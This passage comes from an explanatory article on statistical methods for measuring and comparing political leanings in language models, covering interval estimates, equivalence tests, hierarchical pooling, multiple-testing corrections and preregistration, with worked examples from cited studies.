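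Too few questions cause a similar problem, even in a study of a single model. The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 questions, setting each model's true score. The usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests.

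The failure is easiest to see in extreme results. If a model takes the left-wing side on all 20 questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it does so on 19 of them, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, which for a share *p* of *n* answers is

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

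with *z* equal to 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives 84% to 100% for the model with 20 left-wing answers, and 76% to 99% for the one with 19.

They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a *prior*, an assumption about how plausible each possible score was beforehand. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, including when comparing two models on the same questions and when questions came in groups. This is partly because the main simulations drew the true scores from the same prior that the Bayesian analysis assumed. When the researchers drew the scores differently, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

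The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, is a popular alternative but performed poorly in these simulations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for small evaluations. Resampling three models, for example, can produce only ten different sets. *LigHTS* used bootstrap intervals for its groups of four because the exact tests had so little room to reach significance, but those intervals may well be too narrow. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff loosely based on simulations.

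### Testing whether two models agree

Because of the same weaknesses, "no significant difference" is poor evidence that two models agree, or that two groups do, such as the ten Chinese and ten American models in the Haslett study. To support a claim of agreement, a researcher has to rule out every difference large enough to matter.

An *equivalence test* can show that the difference between models is too small to matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero, short of measuring the whole population. The researcher therefore chooses a *margin*, the smallest difference that would matter, and tests whether the true difference is smaller. The usual method is *two one-sided tests*, one to reject a difference beyond the upper margin and the other to reject a difference beyond the lower margin. If both succeed at the 5%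 level, the researcher can call the models equivalent within that margin. A quick way to check is to see whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Suppose two models answer the same set of policy questions, each question several times, and a researcher decides beforehand that a gap of less than 5 percentage points in their share of left-wing answers is too small to matter. Model A's share is 1 point higher on average, and the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions.

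| Questions | Standard error | Ordinary p-value | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 points | 0.80 | −5.8 to 7.8 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 2 points | 0.62 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Equivalent within 5 points |

With 100 questions, the observed difference is 3 standard errors above the lower margin (p = 0.002) and 2 below the upper one (p = 0.024), so both tests succeed. With 25 questions, the true gap could still be larger than 5 points, although the ordinary p-value is higher and could be mistaken for stronger evidence of agreement.

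*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) makes the same point with heart rates. Two small groups do not differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data cannot rule out a gap of more than three beats per minute. With more measurements, the test can establish equivalence, sometimes even when the difference is statistically significant. One example is the model in the introduction that took the left-wing side on 1,050 of 2,000 questions. Its 90% interval runs from 50.7% to 54.3%, so it has a detectable left lean but is within 5 points of an even split.

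Showing that a model is neutral takes more questions than most tests include. To show that a model is within 10 percentage points of an even split, a researcher needs nearly 70 independent questions, even if the answers divide exactly in half. To have an 80% chance of showing this for a perfectly balanced model, the researcher needs more than 200. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions and the Post used about 30 questions, so neither could establish neutrality by this standard.

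Showing that two kinds of model agree is harder still. With ten models a side and the spread of 1.5 points assumed earlier, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 1.2 points either way, so even an observed difference of zero would not show that the two kinds are within 1 point of each other. For an 80% chance of showing that, the researcher would need about 40 models from each country.

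Whether two sets of scores count as equivalent depends on the margin. With a margin smaller than one point, for example, Marraffini and colleagues might not have found that their new moral statements matched the original ones. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin before collecting data. Otherwise a vendor could look at the results and then choose a margin wide enough to pass. Choosing a margin for political neutrality is also partly a political judgment. Tomek and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the smallest difference that matters, but they ask researchers to state and justify their choice.

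### Getting more from few models

The simplest remedy is to describe the tested models and make no claims about others. Lin recommends this when a study has very few independent models, for example fewer than five. A newspaper that tests six chatbots can report that Gemini gave fewer one-sided answers than GPT-5.5, which is useful to people choosing between them.

Researchers can also generalise from the items tested to similar items, as with the parliamentary motions described earlier. This is the best use of many small studies because it requires no assumption about how models vary, but the conclusions apply only to the models tested.

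Bayesian *hierarchical models* try to learn about individual models and groups of models together. They *pool* information, which means that they pull each model's estimate towards the average of its group, and they pull harder when the model's own data are noisy. In the simplest case, the weight on the model's own score is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²),

where *τ* is the standard deviation between models and *s* is the standard error of this model's score. Suppose a model scores −7 in a group that averages −5, and both *τ* and *s* are 1 point. The weight is one half, so the pooled estimate is −6. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide a framework for such analyses at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the HiBayES software and found that methods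 which ignored the grouping in the data could produce spurious differences between models. In its test of AI agents, hierarchical models gave estimates of the effect of reasoning that were four times less sensitive to the amount and structure of the data than the bootstrap's.

Pooling works well for noisy scores, but it cannot make up for having too few models. With three models a side, the estimate of *τ* is very imprecise. If it is 1 point, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.6 to 2.9 points, even assuming a bell curve. The prior then largely determines how uncertain the comparison looks. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) simulated a related problem in which a researcher pools repeated answers from models that each have their own bias. With only two groups, intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so 86% of the time with one answer per model and 68%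 with ten. When the researcher knew the true amount of variation, the intervals contained the truth 90% of the time. More answers made the average look more precise, but two groups were too few to estimate how large the biases were. Lin suggests a minimum of about 20 models for stable estimates of such variation. A researcher with fewer should at least repeat the analysis with several reasonable priors and report whether the conclusion changes.

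The remaining remedy is to test more models, preferably from new companies. Suppose a researcher has one model from each of five companies and can test five more. If scores for models from the same company correlate at 0.8, adding a second model from each company gives the equivalent of 5.6 independent models, while adding one from each of five new companies gives ten.

That correlation is invented, but there is evidence for the general pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that those with the same provider or architecture made more similar errors. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar errors even when they came from different providers, so adding models from new developers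 would not completely solve the problem. The study measured errors on tests with correct answers, and political leanings may be more or less strongly correlated.

Two models with different names may be the same model. Didenko and colleagues found that Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, both from the Russian company Yandex, gave identical answers on all 214 scenarios where both produced usable results, so their panel of 20 models was effectively a panel of 19.

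### When the tested models are the whole market

Someone might object that none of this matters if a study includes every model that people use, because a census leaves no models out and so needs no confidence interval. If all the leading Chinese models score to the left of all the leading American ones, that is a fact about the market even if the p-value is 0.10.

The objection is right that the number of models adds no sampling uncertainty to a claim about those models alone. But the study still samples questions and answers, and different questions could reverse the order of two models that are close together. The researcher therefore still needs an interval based on the questions. Didenko and colleagues, for example, say that their models are not a random sample and base their intervals on resampling the scenarios.

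Most headlines also go beyond what a census can support. "Chinese training moves models to the left" is a causal claim, and it covers models that nobody has built yet. For such a claim, the current models are a few outcomes of a process that could have turned out differently. Even if a developer's nationality had no effect, three Chinese models would all score to the left of three American ones, or all to the right, in a tenth of cases. The permutation test measures how often chance would produce such a pattern, and it does not require the six models to be a random sample from a larger market.

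The market changes quickly. Törnberg and Schimmel call their results a snapshot of April 2026, and Lin cites research that found large changes in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023, under the same product name. A survey that is complete in spring may therefore be a small, dated sample by autumn. Few studies are complete to begin with. Kim and colleagues could find hundreds of models on public leaderboards, so a panel of six or 20 usually reflects someone's choice of which ones count. The objection is strongest for a buyer choosing this month between two particular systems. That buyer can ignore the limits on comparing countries or companies, but needs enough questions to tell the two systems apart and has to repeat the test when either one changes.

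## Testing many differences at once

A study of several models usually makes many comparisons. A set of *k* models forms *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so six models form 15 and the 26 models in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* form 325. Comparing six models on five moral foundations takes 75 tests, giving the questionnaire in three languages raises that to 225, and using two wordings in each language raises it to 450. Even if the models were identical, about 22 of the 450 tests would give a p-value below 0.05.

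The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For *m* independent tests at the 5% level, when there are no real differences, it is 1 − 0.95*ᵐ*, which is 23% for five tests and 54% for 15. Comparisons between pairs of models aren't independent, because if one model scores high by chance, that affects every pair that includes it. False positives therefore tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting any, but for six identical models (15 pairs) it is still about 37%.

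### What belongs in a family

The *family* is the set of tests that a correction covers, and no statistical rule fixes its size. A sensible approach is to include every test that could have supported the claim. A difference in any of five moral foundations could support the claim "Chinese and American models have different moral values", so the family has at least five tests. If the researcher tested each foundation in three languages and would have made the same claim after finding a difference in any of them, the family has 15 tests.

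Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, give an example from a trial of two heart attack treatments. Fewer patients died under the new treatment, with a p-value of 0.0095, which is significant on its own. But this was one of 15 comparisons of what happened to patients after treatment began, and the strictest common correction would require a p-value below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. Three of the 15 results pass, but the one on deaths doesn't. The trial made 40 comparisons in all, and if they were corrected together as one family, the threshold would be 0.00125 and only two of those three would pass. A researcher who chooses the family after seeing the results can therefore often determine which differences count as significant.

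### Three corrections for five p-values

Suppose a researcher compares Chinese and American models on five moral foundations and gets the p-values below. The last three columns show the threshold each p-value has to meet under each of three corrections.

| Foundation | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Authority | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
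| Care | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Purity | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Differences kept** | | **1** | **2** | **4** |

The *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for each one. Only loyalty passes this threshold. The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If five tests each have a 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting any false positives is at most 5%, however closely the tests are related.

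The *Holm correction*, from *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979), compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Loyalty and authority pass, but care fails because its p-value of 0.020 is above 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. The test stops there, so purity and fairness fail too.

The chance of accepting any false difference stays at or below 5%, even though the thresholds get looser. Suppose the two groups really differ on two foundations and are alike on the other three. The chance that any of those three gets a p-value below 0.05/3 is at most 5%. When the procedure reaches the first of the three, it has accepted at most two results, so the threshold is 0.05/3 or stricter. It can therefore accept a false difference only if one of the three has a p-value below 0.05/3. The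 same reasoning works for any number of real differences.

Holm's method never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni's, and Holm argued that researchers who use Bonferroni's should switch to it. In one of his examples, a researcher runs ten tests, of which four have huge effects, two have moderate effects and four have none. The chance of detecting both moderate effects is 44% with Bonferroni's method and 57% with Holm's. *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* (Aickin and Gensler, 1996) suggests that people neglected Holm's method because he described it as a series of decisions, and expresses it as adjusted p-values instead. With five tests, the researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by 5, the next by 4 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. P-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.20 become 0.020,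 0.044, 0.060, 0.070 and 0.20, which readers can compare with 0.05 as usual. One drawback of Holm's method is that it can't make confidence intervals narrower than Bonferroni's.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* starts with the largest p-value. It compares that with 0.05, the next largest with 0.05 × 4/5, the next with 0.05 × 3/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that doesn't exceed its threshold. Fairness has the largest p-value, which is above 0.05, but purity's p-value of 0.035 is below its threshold of 0.040. Purity and the three foundations with smaller p-values therefore count as significant.

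This method instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The share counts as zero when no result is significant. If no real differences exist, any significant result is false, so the two error rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is usually lower, so a method that limits only this rate can declare more results significant. The 5% is an average over many studies and doesn't mean that each of the four results has a 95% chance of being real. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumes independent tests, but scores on loyalty, authority and purity tend to rise and fall together. Later work extended the guarantee to some kinds of dependence, as Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) note in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*.

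Limiting the family-wise error rate suits cases where one false positive would spoil the conclusion, such as a newspaper naming the chatbots that lean further left than a rival. For screening, where someone tests dozens of political topics to choose a few for closer study, limiting the false discovery rate is suitable. An occasional false positive is tolerable there because the next study will probably expose it.

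### One test first, then the pairs

An *omnibus test* checks whether any of several models differ before the researcher compares them in pairs. The Kruskal–Wallis and Friedman tests are both omnibus tests. Mandujano Reyes recommends an omnibus test followed by corrected pairwise comparisons. To show why, Mandujano Reyes simulated four identical models answering 400 shared questions. In 2,000 repetitions, the six uncorrected pairwise comparisons produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. The rate was 4% with a Bonferroni correction and 5% for a single omnibus test.

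The same paper applied the method to the six small models described earlier, which answered 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed at the 0.05 level, and three of those remained significant under both the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. For one of the three, a mixed model gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, so Mandujano Reyes counts only two significant pairs in that analysis. The third would be significant under Holm, because the third-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.05/13, or 0.0038.

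These are accuracy scores, so they don't show how many models differ in their politics. The arithmetic of false positives still applies to political tests, because it depends on the number of models and the design of the test, not the content of the questions. Political questionnaires are much shorter, so a gap between two models must be larger to be significant. With 1,497 questions, a gap had to be nearly 4 percentage points to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs. On a 62-item questionnaire, it would have to be more than 18 points if left-or-right answers varied as much from item to item.

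Comparisons between pairs of models still need correction after a significant omnibus test. Suppose five models have the same leaning and a sixth is far to their right. The omnibus test will almost certainly be significant because of the sixth model. If the researcher then compares the other five with each other without correction, there is about a 29% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't there.

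### When correction meets a small sample

With four Chinese models and four American ones, an exact permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.029. The Bonferroni threshold for five foundations is 0.01, so no result can pass, even if every Chinese model scores below every American one on all five. Holm's method starts with the same threshold, so no result can pass it either. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, results can be significant only if the groups separate completely on at least three foundations, because the third threshold, 0.03, is the first above 0.029.

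With five models in each group, the lowest possible p-value is 0.008, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.01 for five tests. Adding a second language would make ten tests and lower the threshold to 0.005, which no result could meet. Researchers who plan to correct for multiple tests should therefore check whether any result could pass before they collect data.

Westfall and Young's correction avoids much of this problem. The researcher shuffles the country labels, keeping each model's five scores together, and records the largest standardised difference on any foundation in each arrangement. The adjusted p-value for an observed difference is the share of arrangements whose largest difference is at least as big. With four models a side it can still be as low as 0.029, because using the largest difference already accounts for testing five foundations, so no division by five is needed.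 The correction is also less strict when scores on the foundations are correlated, since there are then fewer separate chances of a false positive. A simpler remedy is to run fewer tests, for example by deciding in advance to combine loyalty, authority and purity into one score.

### Comparisons that nobody counts

All these methods correct only for the tests that the researcher counts. The eight economic scores in the section on rank tests gave p-values of 0.038 with a *t*-test, 0.043 with the approximate Mann–Whitney test and 0.057 with the exact one. A researcher who ran all three but reported only the *t*-test would appear to have run one test and found a difference.

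A researcher who looks at the data and runs only the most promising comparison has the same multiple-testing problem as one who runs every plausible one. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study which reported that very attractive parents had more daughters than other parents (52% against 44%, with a p-value of about 0.015). Interviewers had rated attractiveness on a five-point scale, and the study compared the top rating with the other four. It could also have compared the top two ratings with the bottom three, or used the ratings from another wave of the survey. Gelman and colleagues count 20 plausible comparisons, for which the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0025.

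Studies of language models involve even more of these choices. Four prompt wordings, two ways to treat refusals and three scoring rules give 24 ways to analyse one questionnaire. Each choice can change the result a great deal. In the introduction's example, dropping eight refusals raised a model's left-wing share from 45% to 75%.

The reason for a choice matters as much as the number of options. In their study of political figures, Buyl and colleagues tested about two dozen of 288 possible prompts on 200 of them and kept the prompt that produced the fewest invalid answers. That choice didn't depend on who came out as progressive, so it is much less worrying than choosing the prompt with the most striking result. The team then dropped about 14% of the responses because the model had refused or its description didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary. This filter didn't depend on the ratings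 either, but it could still affect them if models refuse most often for the most controversial people.

When comparing models from the same country, the team tested 61 political tags but charted only the ten largest differences in each direction, with ordinary 95% intervals and no mention of a correction for multiple testing. If two models had no real differences on 61 independent tags, about three intervals would still exclude zero, and the largest difference in either direction would typically be about 2.5 standard errors. Differences picked for being the largest also tend to be overestimates. The team's comparison of Chinese and American models covered nearly 4,000 people, where chance alone would produce about 200 significant results, and the chart shows the 20 most extreme on each side. The names on this chart are more convincing than the intervals, because most of those at each end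 belong to the clear political groups described earlier, whereas chance would pick a random mixture of people.

### Registering a plan

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a comparison of models, the plan should name the models, the prompts, the scoring rule, the treatment of refusals, the family of tests and the correction for multiple testing. Researchers can still depart from the plan, but readers can see where they did.

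In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026), six models rated the acceptability of acts such as paying off a traffic officer, in nine languages. One registered prediction was that ratings would differ more between two languages if their speakers' countries differed more in corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. When the scenarios left it unclear how well the institutions worked, the correlation between these two differences was 0.158 (p = 0.206). After seeing the data, Powdthavee removed Chinese, and the correlation rose to 0.517 (p = 0.033).

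Researchers had some reason to treat Chinese separately, since earlier research had found that models give Western-looking answers even in Mandarin. But a researcher could have found a reason to remove any of the nine languages, and a Bonferroni threshold for nine such analyses would be 0.0056. Powdthavee labels the result exploratory and says a new study should specify the exclusion in advance.

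The plan also included a Westfall–Young correction for three main hypotheses. Powdthavee dropped the correction and listed this among eight deviations from the plan. The three p-values were 0.086, 0.206 and 0.036. None would be significant under Holm's method, which requires the smallest to be below 0.0167. A secondary comparison, between the unclear scenarios and ordinary personal dilemmas, had a p-value of 0.007. It would be significant after a Bonferroni correction even in a family of five that included all the secondary comparisons.

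Powdthavee dropped the correction because the study relied on *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses and, in his view, don't need the same adjustment. This is doubtful. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) calls the treatment of multiple Bayesian comparisons "still unclear" and says the suggested solution is a hierarchical model, whereas Powdthavee's Bayes factors came from separate tests. In any case, the Bayes factor for the result with a p-value of 0.036 was only 1.7, which is very weak evidence.

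Preregistration is also easier to get around with language models than with people. Recruiting 1,000 participants twice is expensive and hard to hide, but a researcher can privately give six models a questionnaire in an afternoon and then register the result as a prediction. Testing the prediction on new items, or on models released after registration, gives better protection.

### Showing every reasonable analysis

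When several analyses are equally defensible, a researcher can run all of them and report the results together. Suppose all 24 defensible analyses of one questionnaire put model A to the left of model B, by between 2 and 9 percentage points. Readers then know that the choice among these analyses affects the size of the difference but not its direction. The 24 results don't independently confirm each other, because they use the same answers. If only 13 of them put A on the left, a paper reporting only one of the 13 would be misleading even if its p-value were tiny.

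*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats prompt templates and settings as a sample from a larger set and estimates, from only a few trials, how much a system's performance varies across them. Researchers measuring leanings could use this method to estimate how much their results depend on the prompt, instead of relying on a single prompt.

### Pooling as an alternative to correction

Gelman and colleagues prefer to use multilevel models (the hierarchical models described in the previous section) instead of corrections. Pooling moves the estimates closer together, so fewer differences look large, whereas a classical correction widens the intervals around unchanged estimates.

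The amount of pooling depends on the data. If *τ* is the standard deviation between models and *s* is the standard error of each model's score, pooling multiplies the number of standard errors between two models by

*τ* / √(*τ*² + *s*²).

Suppose two models are 2.5 standard errors apart, which is significant in an uncorrected test. If *τ* and *s* are equal, the factor is 0.71 and the gap falls to 1.8, below the usual cutoff of 1.96. If *τ* is three times *s*, the factor is 0.95 and the gap is still 2.4. The method therefore requires a larger uncorrected gap for significance when the models look alike than when they clearly differ, whereas Bonferroni applies the same threshold in both cases.

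Gelman's team tested this in simulations based on eight schools, which form 28 pairs. When the true differences were small compared with the noise, ordinary tests found at least one significant pair in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. The multilevel analysis found a significant pair in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences were in the right direction. When real differences are large, multilevel analysis can find more of them than a correction for multiple tests. In a comparison of mathematics scores across American states, it found clear differences between more pairs of states than a test that controlled the false discovery rate.

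Pooling only replaces a correction if it applies to the quantities that the researcher compares. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared laypeople, scientists and language models without a correction, partly because its regressions had random effects for participants and for the scientific conclusions they judged. Those random effects pool the estimates for individual participants and conclusions. They don't pull the groups' averages towards one another, so a study that compares several groups still has to account for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes also uses random effects for questions but not for models, and therefore corrects the comparisons between models.

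Pooling also cannot make up for a missing comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that a hierarchical model can produce estimates even where nothing in the data connects the things it compares. If a study tested Chinese models only in Chinese and American models only in English, the analysis could still produce separate estimates for country and language, but its assumptions would determine how much of the difference was attributed to each.

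### The case against routine correction

Classical corrections guard against finding a difference when the true difference is exactly zero. Gelman and colleagues object to this starting point. Two models with different training data almost certainly differ at least slightly on immigration. They think the errors that matter are getting the direction of a difference wrong and badly misjudging its size. Corrections also make real differences harder to detect and put thorough researchers at a disadvantage. A researcher who tests five moral foundations in one paper must use a significance threshold of 0.01 for each, while five researchers who publish one foundation apiece can all use 0.05.

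The first objection is right about exact zeros, but it doesn't make uncorrected tests safe. In the simulation with small differences, no two schools were exactly equal, yet more than a third of the significant results from ordinary tests were in the wrong direction. Gelman's team accepts that some adjustment is "clearly necessary" there, and that even a classical correction may be reasonable for the study of attractive parents, because real differences in sex ratios are tiny. Differences between successive versions of the same chatbot may well be tiny too. The complaint about thoroughness is stronger, but it is mainly an argument for dividing tests into families by claim. Correcting each claim on its own is defensible if a paper makes five separate claims and reports every result, but if it tests five foundations and puts the one significant difference in its title, the other four tests belong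 in the family.

Whether a correction is cautious also depends on what the researcher wants to show. Each added test makes a real asymmetry harder to detect after correction, which raises the standard of proof for a newspaper accusing a model of bias but lowers it for a vendor denying bias. Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, tested its own model for political bias with 556 sets of matched prompts. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes using signed-rank tests with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and reports "no statistically robust" difference in quality between opposing political positions in English. It doesn't state how large an asymmetry the tests could have missed.

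A vendor that wants to claim neutrality on every topic should instead show that its model passes an equivalence test on each one. These tests need no correction, because the model must pass all of them. If the model is biased on even one topic, the vendor can wrongly claim neutrality only if the model passes that topic's test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.
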